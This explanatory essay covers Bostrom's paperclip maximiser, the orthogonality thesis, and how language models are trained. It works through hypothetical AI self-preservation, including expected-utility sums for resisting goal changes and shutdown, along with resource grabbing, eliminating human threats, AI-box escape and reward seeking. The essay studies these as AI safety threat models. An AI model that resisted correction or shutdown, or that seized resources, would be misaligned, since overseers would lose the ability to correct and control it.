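# Bostrom's paperclip maximiser and the orthogonality thesis

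## Goals, intelligence and how AI systems are trained

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how far a machine's abilities constrain its goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that people can infer very little about a machine's goals from its abilities, even if it is far more capable than any person at science, business and persuasion. His statement of this view, the orthogonality thesis, is now a common starting point in research on AI safety. Others expect such a machine's abilities to indicate its goals, because a mind able to outthink every philosopher ought to notice when a goal is pointless or cruel.

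Bostrom developed these ideas at the University of Oxford, mainly in three texts. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) described a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) stated the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. His book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) brought these ideas to a large readership. All three texts rely on words such as "goal" and "intelligence", which people use loosely in ordinary speech but Bostrom uses in a fairly strict sense.

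### Goals

It is hard to settle whether a machine has goals at all. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at the same Oxford institute, acknowledges this in *General Purpose Intelligence*, his defence of Bostrom's thesis. He adopts an informal test, under which an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If an agent ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, for example, an observer can infer that making ice cream is one of its goals. A car's satnav passes the test in a limited way, because its directions lead to the same address wherever the driver starts and however many turnings she misses. A wind-up toy fails because it walks straight ahead, so where it ends up depends on where it started and which way it was facing.

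The test is generous enough that a marble in a bowl passes it. The marble comes to rest at the bottom wherever it is released, though few people would say it has a goal. A coin in its path will stop it, whereas a commuter who finds the trains on strike takes the bus and still gets to the office. The difference seems to be one of degree, in how many kinds of obstacle each can get round. The test also concerns only behaviour, so a system can pass it without being conscious or feeling anything.

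A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to reach a final goal. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return. Most adults in modern societies file one to avoid trouble that would get in the way of everything else they care about. If the government abolished tax returns, people would stop filing them and would not feel that they had lost anything. A parent's wish for a child to be happy is a final goal, because the parent would still want it even if it led to nothing else.

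Asking what would happen if the link to other goals broke is a good way to tell the two kinds of goal apart, and often the only way. If one employee works late every night because she loves the work and another does so to save for a house, their behaviour looks the same until the house is paid for. Bostrom remarks that people have so many competing drives, plans and ideals, which come and go with their state of mind, that there is often no obvious way to identify a person's top goal, and that a person may not have one.

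### Intelligence

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning". Means-ends reasoning is working out which steps lead to a given result. An accountant who knows the tax code thoroughly can use that knowledge to keep a hospice solvent or to hide a drug dealer's money, and she is equally intelligent in both jobs under this definition. The definition does not include kindness or wisdom about what is worth doing. Armstrong thinks "efficiency" would be a better word, and keeps "intelligence" only because it is well established.

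Bostrom chose this narrow definition of intelligence because he wanted to predict what different kinds of system would do, and a system that plans well can have large effects on the world whether or not a philosopher would call it rational. Someone who counts good judgement about ends as part of intelligence will find it almost contradictory for a highly intelligent being to have a stupid goal. Under Bostrom's definition this is not a contradiction, but whether skill at planning does in fact bring better goals with it remains an open question.

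In 2003 Bostrom defined a superintelligence a little more loosely, as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including "general wisdom". A reader who thinks wisdom covers the choice of goals as well as the means of achieving them could object that a machine devoted to paperclips does not fit this definition. His 2012 account of intelligence avoids that objection.

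The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter offer a rival definition. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) informally describes intelligence in their sense as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their definition measures results across many environments instead of listing skills, as Bostrom's does. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, planned superbly within chess but would rank low on their measure because it could do nothing else. The review adds that the measure is relevant to control, because when two agents with conflicting goals share an environment and one is much more intelligent, that agent will typically get its way. Neither definition specifies what an agent's goals are.

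### Expected utility

Decision theorists have a compact way to describe an agent that pursues its goals as well as its knowledge allows. Assign every possible outcome a number, called its utility, which records how much the agent wants that outcome. Then, for each action open to the agent, multiply the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and add up the results:

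EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* runs over all the outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*, and U(o) is the utility of *o*. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose a traveller can get to the airport by bus or taxi. She rates catching her flight after a cheap bus ride at 100, catching it after an expensive taxi ride at 90, and missing it at 0 either way. The bus arrives in time on 80 per cent of days and the taxi on 95 per cent.

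EU(bus) = 0.80 × 100 + 0.20 × 0 = 80

EU(taxi) = 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 0 = 85.5

She takes the taxi, even though the best that can happen by taxi is worse than the best that can happen by bus. Now give the same choice to a poorer traveller, who rates catching the flight by taxi at only 70. The taxi's total falls to 0.95 × 70 = 66.5, and he takes the bus. The two travellers agree about the traffic and do the sum in the same way. P holds what an agent believes about the world and U holds what it wants, and here only U has changed. (The size of the numbers has no meaning by itself. If she multiplied all her utilities by ten, she would make exactly the same choices.)

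Armstrong distinguishes two ways of using a utility function. An engineer might write one into a program, which then consults it before every decision. Or an observer might use one to summarise the preferences that something already has, as economists do with shoppers. Armstrong points out that neural networks and human beings are not built around a written-in utility function. This matters because the AI systems people now use are neural networks.

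### How a language model is made

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large network of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called a weight. The weights start out more or less random, and a training algorithm, not a person, adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs improve. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes AI assistants as "grown" rather than programmed in its post on the *persona selection model*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, sets out the main stages of training.

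Pre-training comes first. The algorithm shows the network a stretch of text, such as "She put the kettle on and made a cup of", and the network produces a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. The algorithm compares these probabilities with the token the human author actually wrote, and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. It repeats this step an enormous number of times. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, including prose in many languages, software code and mathematics. For leading models, the process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

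Pre-training produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but has no particular tendency to help anyone. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. To predict what people write, it has to learn a lot about how they think and talk. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters at this stage, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant that users meet. This is a theory, though the paper cites several kinds of evidence for it.

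Next, developers fine-tune the base model, which means they train it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. To make an assistant, they use sample conversations with the kind of replies they want, and the model still learns by imitation.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces its own outputs. Each output gets a score, called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare answers, and developers commonly train a second model to predict the raters' preferences and supply scores on a large scale. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program assigns the reward, for instance by checking the answer to a maths problem or running tests on code.

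Developers have recently improved models a lot by training them to write out intermediate steps before they answer. They also connect models to tools such as a web browser, a memory store and a computer interface. These additions turn a model into an AI agent, which can work through a long task with little supervision, usually towards a goal the user has typed in plain language.

### Why reward is not a goal

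In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that the training procedure uses to change the model's weights. This differs from the role of U in the expected utility formula, so a model trained on reward need not have reward as its goal. Once the model is in use, there is usually no reward, and the model keeps the behaviour it acquired in training.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who publishes as TurnTrout, argued for distinguishing the reward used in training from the goals a system acquires in the essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processes inside the robot that led to it, such as recognising a crisp packet, reaching for it and steering towards the bin. Since those processes concerned rubbish, the robot acquires dispositions to do with rubbish, and a desire for button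 presses would need some further explanation. Turner describes a system with such a desire as a "reward optimizer", meaning that it reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. Such a robot would leave the rubbish on the floor if it could press the button itself.

The essay's second point is that a developer who knows the reward exactly may still not know what the trained system is aiming at. Suppose an agent earns reward only by reaching a certain object, which is the only red thing in its training environment. An agent that seeks the object and an agent that seeks red things will earn identical scores, and further training in that environment will not separate them. The difference shows only when someone adds a second red thing.

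The reward may also represent the developer's goals poorly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's final goals with their instrumental ones. For example, a rater who cares about accuracy might give high marks to answers with many footnotes, because footnotes usually go with accuracy. Training would then favour footnotes whether or not they were accurate.

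TurnTrout has since revised part of his 2022 argument. He had assumed that a system early in reinforcement learning would know nothing about reward and so could hardly start out seeking it. In a later essay he concedes that this is wrong for language models, which learn the concept of reward in pre-training. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did, although he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously make it a system's main aim. A contributor to the forum thread *when is reward ever the optimization target* rejects the 2022 claim even for the class of algorithms it was meant to cover, because training can produce a network that itself continues to learn as it runs. Even so, reward is not by definition a trained system's goal. Some systems may have it as a goal and others may not, so one has to examine the particular system to find out.

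Developers acknowledge that training may not give a model the values they intended. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values the company hopes its models will have, warns that current models may come out of training with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. The developers might have specified the values badly, used a flawed training method, or both, and the model itself might be unaware of the problem.

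This makes it hard to say what a language model's final goals are, or whether it has any. An agent told to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon may well pass Armstrong's test, since it tries a second website when the first one fails and still gets a ticket. Booking the flight could be a means to another goal, such as pleasing the user or staying in the role of a helpful assistant. The instruction could also just trigger a disposition to book the flight, with no deeper goal behind it. Engineers cannot settle the question by reading U in the program, because they would find billions of weights there instead.

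## The paperclip maximiser and the reasoning behind it

Bostrom stipulates the paperclip maximiser's goal, so there are no weights to interpret to find it. This makes the thought experiment a poor description of a language model, but it is more useful for working out what a very capable agent would do once it had a goal.

### The example in Bostrom's writing

Bostrom's 2003 paper mentions paperclips twice. They first appear in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies, under the heading that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. People rarely make willing slaves, he writes, but a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal and no wish to rebel. He finds it just as possible that one could have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would fight any attempt to change it. Bostrom uses both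 examples to warn readers against reading human psychology into a machine.

The second mention comes later, in the discussion of risks. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the result is a superintelligence whose top goal is manufacturing paperclips. It converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom covers this scenario in one sentence and does not describe the mistake. The next sentence describes a subtler failure, a world that people today might think desirable but that has lost things essential to human flourishing. Bostrom ends by recommending that people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could help prevent other catastrophes, such as a war fought with advanced nanotechnology.

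In 2012 Bostrom listed making paperclips alongside two other odd goals, counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi for ever. He claimed in passing that goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values. More importantly, he added a general argument for why agents with any of these goals might come into conflict with people. In his 2014 book, the machine manages production in a factory and is an example of "infrastructure profusion". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's notes on the relevant chapter, explains this as an AI redirecting most resources to infrastructure for its goal, at people's expense.

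### Who thought of it first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, may have come up with the example first. In a message posted on 11 March 2003 to Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, he mentioned in passing a machine intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference that summer and put it online in early August, about five months after Yudkowsky's message. But authors usually submit conference papers months ahead, so Bostrom may already have written his when the message appeared.

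The two men certainly knew each other's ideas. Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky twice, though not for the paperclips. Four years earlier, someone on the same list could not imagine an advanced AI worrying about anything "as prosaic as its supply of atoms", and Bostrom (1999) began his reply, *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, with "Why not?"

Yudkowsky said in 2018 that, as far as he knew, he was the first. In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier and fuller message that he remembered writing, but none seems to have turned up. The edit history of the Alignment Forum's *Paperclip Maximizer* page shows that editors first credited Bostrom, then conversations between the two men in about 2003, then Yudkowsky's message. Yudkowsky has the earliest known use of the idea and Bostrom wrote the earliest known paper on it, but either could have got it from the other, or they could have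 reached it separately.

In Bostrom's 2003 version, programmers give the machine the wrong goal. According to the LessWrong wiki's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Yudkowsky has since said that he meant the story to describe a case in which people give the AI one goal but its internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to humans. Researchers call the first mistake an outer alignment failure and the second an inner alignment failure.

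Suppose developers train a system to run a hospital, and it performs excellently in training. However, it has acquired a preference that merely happened to go with good results, much as an agent rewarded for reaching a red object might come to seek red things. Once the system is powerful enough to satisfy that preference by any means, the most efficient way is to fill space with tiny molecular coils that look a little like paperclips, which nobody intended it to make. The wiki's editors now call the machine a "squiggle maximiser", since many readers had taken the older name to mean a machine that someone had ordered to make paperclips.

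Programmers who wrote down the wrong goal can try to write a better one, but in Yudkowsky's version they may have described the right goal perfectly and still get squiggles. It is hard to check whether he had this in mind from the start, because his March 2003 message mentions the machine without explaining how it got its goal. A wiki editor seems to have had the same doubt. The page used to present the original lesson as fact, and the editor changed it to report what Yudkowsky has since stated.

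### From a goal to its means

The rest of the reasoning is the same however the machine got its goal. It starts from the words "as many as possible". Unlike the goal of drinking a cup of tea, the goal of having as many paperclips as possible can never be completed, because a machine with a trillion paperclips would still prefer to have one more.

Yudkowsky described the machine's reasoning in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), a conversation published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. The machine works out how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and which policy would produce a very large number of them. Both are questions of fact. A system that keeps answering them and acts on the answers is a paperclip maximiser, and on his account it needs nothing else. In expected-utility terms, the utility U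 is the number of paperclips, and all the difficulty is in estimating the probabilities P.

Bostrom uses the instrumental convergence thesis to predict what such a system would do. The thesis is that some means would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Money is an example among people, since a woman who runs a soup kitchen and a man who collects sports cars both want more of it. Bostrom credits Stephen Omohundro, who wrote about "basic AI drives" in 2008. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests that the machine feels an urge, and his argument requires only that the machine can work out what would help.

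Staying in operation is one example. A machine that is switched off makes no paperclips, so it has a reason to keep running even if it doesn't value its own existence. Harris recalls the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson saying that he would simply unplug such a machine or shoot it with a shotgun. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky replies that Tyson should imagine being the clever one inside the box while a duller creature points the gun. In that position, Tyson would hardly begin by making threats. The machine may not have a reason to preserve any particular computer, though. Software can copy itself, and Bostrom thinks a software agent might care little about losing one body as long as something kept pursuing the goal.

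An agent also has reason to become more intelligent, since better planning would produce more paperclips. Bostrom qualifies this claim because thinking uses time and energy, and an agent that can rely on expert advice may not need much intelligence of its own. He mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. Extra intelligence would be most useful to an agent with an open-ended goal and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, because that agent might get to decide how the whole future goes.

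Better technology helps in a similar way, by turning the same steel and electricity into more paperclips, provided the gain outweighs the resources spent developing it. The last of Bostrom's instrumental goals is acquiring resources. He argues that even a machine with no one to impress would want more than a modest supply, partly because mature technology would make resources much easier to acquire. The machine would need to launch only one spacecraft if that spacecraft could build copies of itself from whatever it found at its destination. The copies would make further copies, and each new planet would require almost no extra effort from the sender, so even a slight benefit would justify taking it. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to build defences, or computers for planning how to use the home planet better.

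An observer cannot predict from this which actions a superintelligence would take. Bostrom stresses that it could pursue these means by plans that would never occur to a person.

### Why the agent refuses a new goal

The remaining instrumental goal Bostrom describes is goal-content integrity. An agent has reason to prevent changes to its present final goals. He thinks this goal is in a sense more fundamental than survival.

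Suppose the machine expects a million paperclips to exist eventually if its engineers leave it alone. A thousand are already in the warehouse. The engineers propose to rewrite its goal so that it wants staples, after which it would make a million staples and no more paperclips. The machine has to compare the two futures, and the only scale it has for doing so is the one it uses now:

EU(keep the goal) = 1,000,000

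EU(accept the change) = 1,000

The paperclip maximiser refuses to have its goal changed to making staples because it compares the futures with and without the change by how many paperclips each contains. After the change, it would judge the same two futures by staples and be glad of the change, but it makes the decision while its goal is still paperclips.

The sums also show why Bostrom's machine would resist "with all its might", even if it had only a 20 per cent chance of stopping the engineers and a successful attempt used up wire for 50,000 paperclips. If the attempt failed, the rewrite would go ahead and only the thousand paperclips in the warehouse would remain.

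EU(resist) = 0.20 × 950,000 + 0.80 × 1,000 = 190,800

Even at poor odds, resisting is about 190 times better than giving in. If the engineers would melt down the thousand paperclips after a failed attempt, the machine would still resist whenever its chance of success was better than about 1 in 950. If it had no chance, it would gain nothing by resisting. The same goal could therefore lead the machine to submit or resist, depending on how it rated its chances.

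The argument applies to good goals as well as pointless ones. In 2003 Bostrom used it to reassure readers that an initially friendly superintelligence would have reason to stay friendly, just as a friend would not try to become someone who wants to hurt you. He recommended building machines with an explicit top goal so that the argument would apply to them. It may not apply to people, who may have no top goal. In 2012 he listed exceptions for artificial agents too, such as an agent that changes a goal so that others will trust it. The argument also does not cover instrumental goals, so a paperclip maximiser would switch from steel to aluminium if it found aluminium cheaper.

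### Harm without malice

A paperclip maximiser could endanger people without being hostile to them, because they live among the things it could use. The LessWrong wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, an older version of the page on squiggles, opens with Yudkowsky's much-repeated line that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, which Caplan reproduces, Yudkowsky said that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of the same resources. For a paperclip maximiser, that is the paperclips it could have made.

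Human bodies would be a trivial source of atoms, since all living people together weigh less than a ten-trillionth of what the Earth weighs. People would be in much more danger from losing what they depend on, if factories spread over farmland or the machine diverted the electricity supply. They would also be in danger because they could interfere, for example by switching the machine off. Bostrom writes that such an agent would in many situations have reason to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goals.

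Bostrom concedes that the machine might behave well for a long time. It would help people for as long as that was the best way to get paperclips. If it came to predict more paperclips from a world without people, its behaviour would change at once, even though its goal had not. Bostrom therefore thinks it is dangerous to rely on a superintelligence's instrumental reasons to keep it safe.

### Thirty-two paperclips

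Asking for fewer paperclips may not solve the problem. Bostrom argues in a footnote that even an agent whose final goal is to make exactly 32 could acquire resources without limit. The version in *Superintelligence* uses a million paperclips, but the argument doesn't depend on the number.

Suppose the agent scores the outcome 1 if 32 paperclips meet the specification and 0 otherwise. It makes them, counts them and is 99.9 per cent sure that it has succeeded, since it might have miscounted or made one paperclip slightly too short. A recount would find most such mistakes and let the agent correct them, which would raise its confidence to 99.99 per cent.

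EU(stop now) = 0.999

EU(recount, then stop) = 0.9999

If a recount has no downside, the agent recounts and then faces the same choice again. Suppose each further recount also removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt.

| Recounts so far | Probability of success | Gain from one more recount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.0009 |
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.00009 |
| 2 | 0.99999 | 0.000009 |
| 3 | 0.999999 | 0.0000009 |

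The gain from each recount shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, because a reasonable agent never becomes completely certain. An expected utility maximiser prefers any gain, however small, to none, so it never stops recounting. The early recounts are harmless, but later ones might need better instruments to rule out ever less likely mistakes, then more computers to check the instruments, and the agent would have to acquire the resources for both.

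Suppose the agent now loses 0.0001 points for every recount. The first recount raises the probability of success by 0.0009, which outweighs the penalty. The second would raise it by 0.00009, slightly less than the penalty, so the agent stops after one. A far smaller penalty would still work: at a trillionth of a point per recount, the agent would stop after nine.

Bostrom's argument already allows for this, since he says the agent would continue only if there were no relevant cost to it and nothing better for it to do. The electricity bill is a cost to the owner, but not to an agent that cares only about 32 paperclips, and such an agent has nothing else to do. It would stop recounting only if its designers built a penalty into its goal or if it had other goals that recounting interfered with. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom accepts that an agent might stop if its final goal included a penalty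 for strategies with excessively wide effects on the world.

A penalty for each recount would discourage a hundred small checks, but it would treat one check using a planet's worth of equipment as a single recount. A penalty on energy or materials would discourage the large check too. *Superintelligence 12* suggests short time horizons as another way to make large investments unattractive. An agent that cares only about having 32 paperclips at noon has nothing to gain afterwards, though it might still use vast resources to prepare during the morning. In the discussion below those notes, contributors proposed limits on energy, on physical space and on how much certainty the agent should seek. One of them replied that Bostrom had considered similar limits and still thought such an agent extremely difficult to constrain.

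The case shows that a modest-sounding goal can still be unsafe, but not that every modest goal leads to disaster, since a tiny penalty of the right kind is enough to stop the recounting.

### What the story takes for granted

The disaster depends heavily on how powerful the machine is. The older LessWrong wiki page notes that a paperclip maximiser with roughly human intelligence might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them or start manufacturing them. These activities would be fairly harmless. To end the world, the machine would have to become able to overpower everyone else.

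In 2003 Bostrom thought it plausible that the first superintelligence would be very powerful, and "quite possibly" unrivalled. He also thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, which would leave little time to notice a mistake. He cited "preliminary experimental evidence" for the claim that even a machine confined to a text screen could talk its way out. This evidence was the AI-box experiment, in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI in an online chat and a volunteer played the gatekeeper. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky recalls promising one volunteer $10 if the volunteer had not let the AI out after a couple of hours. The volunteer later confirmed in a signed email that he had let it out. The experiment is a reason not to put much trust in gatekeepers, but it is weak evidence about what a machine could do to the world, because it showed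 only one human persuading another in a game with almost nothing at stake.

Rivals would also change the reasoning. Bostrom's strongest claims about resources concern what he calls a singleton, an agent with no significant rivals or opposition. If other agents of similar power had already taken the accessible resources, a newcomer might have nowhere to expand, and an agent without efficient technology might not find expansion worthwhile. A paperclip maximiser with equally powerful rivals might well buy its steel rather than seize it. Bostrom admits that strategic considerations among several superintelligences could qualify his conclusions in ways that nobody yet fully understands.

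The machine must also have a single goal with no upper limit, and must always choose the option with the highest score. One contributor to the reading group objected that people instead *satisfice*, Herbert Simon's word for settling on an answer that is good enough, and thought a sensibly designed mind would too. Another replied that people who wrote a mind from scratch, and understood what they were doing, could give it one utility function. That may be true, but the developers of today's language models do not write minds from scratch in that sense.

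The story also assumes that an extremely intelligent mind could want only paperclips, which Bostrom said in 2003 seems perfectly possible. Because the story assumes this, it isn't evidence for the orthogonality thesis. It does show that if such a machine existed, with enough power and no effective opposition, people could lose everything without the machine hating them or making an error in reasoning.

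### Two misreadings

Bostrom said in 2014 that he did not expect the paperclip scenario to happen as such, though some readers take it for a forecast and find it silly. According to the older wiki page, paperclips suit the example partly because nobody is likely to build such a machine, and because they carry little emotional charge, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The same reasoning can apply to a more attractive goal. A machine whose only goal was to eliminate cancer could achieve it by instantly killing everyone who might get it.

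The other misreading is that the machine misunderstands its orders, like a genie that takes a wish too literally. *Superintelligence 12* gives the example of an AI with the goal of making people smile, which it achieves by manipulating their facial muscles directly. Bostrom argues that an AI this clever would know what its makers meant, but its goal is to produce smiles, and its makers did not give it the goal of doing what they meant. Similarly, a tax adviser who finds a loophole usually understands what the legislators intended, and that understanding may even have helped him find it.

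In his 2003 paper, Bostrom suggested that people could ask a superintelligence to work out the real intention behind their requests. This would help a great deal if the machine's goal were already to do what people intended. A paperclip maximiser could work out their intentions just as accurately, but it would use that knowledge to make more paperclips.

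## What the orthogonality thesis claims

The paperclip story assumes that an extremely intelligent mind could want only paperclips. The orthogonality thesis generalises that assumption. In 2012 Bostrom described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes" along which possible agents can "freely vary", meaning that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

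Orthogonal lines meet at a right angle, so moving along one doesn't change your position along the other. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other, where each point is a logically possible agent. The picture is loose because intelligence runs from low to high, while goals such as making paperclips and calculating the decimals of pi have no natural order. Bostrom is claiming that these agents are possible, not that clever agents are no likelier to have one goal than another. The word "orthogonal" can mislead readers on this point because statisticians often use it to mean uncorrelated. His 2014 book, as quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), leaves out the axes but keeps the qualifiers "more or less" and "in principle".

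### "More or less" and "in principle"

Bostrom mentions three constraints on which levels of intelligence can be paired with which goals, and he considers all three weak. One is that a very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold a very complex goal.

Having a goal may also require that the goal be connected to how the agent makes decisions. Suppose a company stores the text of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in a robot vacuum cleaner's memory. The text has no effect on where the robot goes, so it would be odd to count human rights among its goals. Connecting the text to the robot's decisions would take processing power and perhaps a good deal of intelligence, since the robot would have to work out which of its movements respect human rights.

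Bostrom's last constraint applies to minds that can modify themselves. An intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. The phrase "more or less" allows for all these exceptions. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, take the repeated phrase as a sign that Bostrom was describing what is typically possible, not an infallible principle.

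Bostrom qualifies "in principle" in a footnote. He writes that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, but that it might not be easy to give a superintelligence a particular goal, even for people who already knew how to build the intelligence. He says this of both arbitrary and "human-respecting" goals, so a developer could fail whether they wanted a paperclip maximiser or a kind machine.

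### Why Armstrong calls the literal thesis false

Armstrong defends a version of the thesis but concedes at the start that it is false if taken literally. One of his counterexamples is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become. Roughly speaking, any consistent reasoning system that can do arithmetic has a Gödel statement, which is true but which the system cannot prove. If the agent becomes that being, it can no longer prove the statement. He also mentions an agent that wants to be much less efficient, and one that wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient. Such an agent would not stay clever, and it is hard to see how it could have become clever.

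Armstrong's version of the thesis excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. It also excludes goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or one that the agent needs twenty years to look up each time. It includes impossible goals, since an agent can want to disprove a basic law of logic even though it will never succeed.

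He drops the phrase "freely vary" too, because it suggests an agent whose intelligence changes while its goal stays the same, which he thinks would be hard to define. He claims only that agents with these combinations of intelligence and goals could exist. Since any agent can be made less intelligent, he needs to defend the claim only for highly intelligent ones. His narrower thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's intelligence.

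Miller and colleagues notice another ambiguity in "freely vary". Bostrom does not say whether a pairing of intelligence and goal has to be possible in every environment or only in some. In their example, a paperclip maximiser of about human intelligence realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. They would have no reason to believe a promise to look after them, so it rewrites its own goal to give their wishes the same weight as paperclips, and lets them see the change. It expects more paperclips this way than if they switched it off. Its goal now depends partly on its intelligence, because it has to be clever enough to see the advantage of the change.

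They offer this as a counterexample to the claim that any pairing of intelligence and goal could exist in any environment. They accept that each pairing could exist in some environment, and that a machine far more powerful than everyone around it could keep its original goal.

### The possibility version

Writers have used the thesis to make at least four different claims. The mildest is the possibility version, that highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal could exist. Bostrom and Armstrong both assert it. So does MIRI's *agi ruin*, but only for a "compact goal", meaning roughly one with a short description. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, describes it as a claim about the whole range of possible designs for a mind. For each goal there must be at least one design that could pursue it, but there may be many goals that a particular design can't pursue. His example is AIXI-tl,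 a theoretical agent that can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to make it care about diamonds out in the world, but an agent with another design might care about them.

To refute the possibility version, someone would have to show that there is a goal, simple enough and with no mention of intelligence, that no highly intelligent agent could have. This would probably take a proof, since looking at existing machines could not show it. A reader commenting on a copy of Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Orthogonality Thesis* suspects that such proofs exist. There are infinitely many whole numbers, but none has two different prime factorisations. Likewise, the vast number of possible minds does not guarantee that one of them wants paperclips.

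Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different doubt in the same discussion. With unlimited computing power, even a crude search through every possible plan would count as powerful. But real machines have limited resources, so he thought the interesting question was whether an agent with an odd goal could use them as efficiently as any other agent.

### The equal-difficulty version

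Yudkowsky answers yes to Christiano's question, and calls this equal-difficulty version the strong form of the thesis. Suppose an alien credibly offers people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. They would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many while still feeding themselves. Yudkowsky claims that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as an equally intelligent agent that does it for the money. Any difficulty comes from the task itself. For example, nobody could make a scrambled digital fingerprint of the whole universe come out as zero, however much the alien paid, and an agent that wanted this for its own sake would do no better.

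*Orthogonality*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is slightly more cautious. It says that pursuing a goal for its own sake is "almost never that much harder" than pursuing it as a means to something else.

Yudkowsky says he would be wrong if a paperclip maximiser needed a blind spot to stop it noticing that paperclips are pointless, and this made it plan worse than an agent that was paid to make paperclips. He would also count it as evidence against his view if agents with odd goals had unusual trouble keeping those goals or passing them on to their successors.

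Yudkowsky was about 99 per cent confident in the thesis, which Christiano thought far too high. They turned out to be using different standards. Yudkowsky would have been satisfied with a paperclip maximiser 95 per cent as efficient at thinking as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had assumed that the thesis required the gap in efficiency to shrink towards zero as agents became more sophisticated, and he gave several reasons why it might not. For example, a powerful agent might contain many processes that tend to spread in ways that harm its overall goal, and it would have to work to keep them in check. An agent that didn't mind which of them spread could avoid that work.

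Christiano also estimated what a small handicap would cost in a race between two projects to take over the world. He supposed that productivity varies at random from project to project, typically by a factor of two, and that the more productive project wins. In his model, the chance that a project with efficiency *e* beats a rival with efficiency 1 is

P(win) = Φ(ln *e* / (√2 × ln 2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. At 95 per cent efficiency, the chance of winning is about 48 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for equals. Christiano called a loss of this size "regrettable but far from catastrophic". At half the rival's efficiency, the same formula gives about 24 per cent. The equal-difficulty version could therefore be false without making much practical difference, as long as the handicap was small.

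### The buildability version

An agent could be possible, and perfectly efficient, even if nobody knew how to make it. According to the buildability version of the thesis, people who could build highly intelligent agents could build them with almost any final goal. Armstrong argues for this version for both human-level and superintelligent machines. He admits that his arguments make it more likely but don't prove it, and for these machines he aims to show only that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's possible goals.

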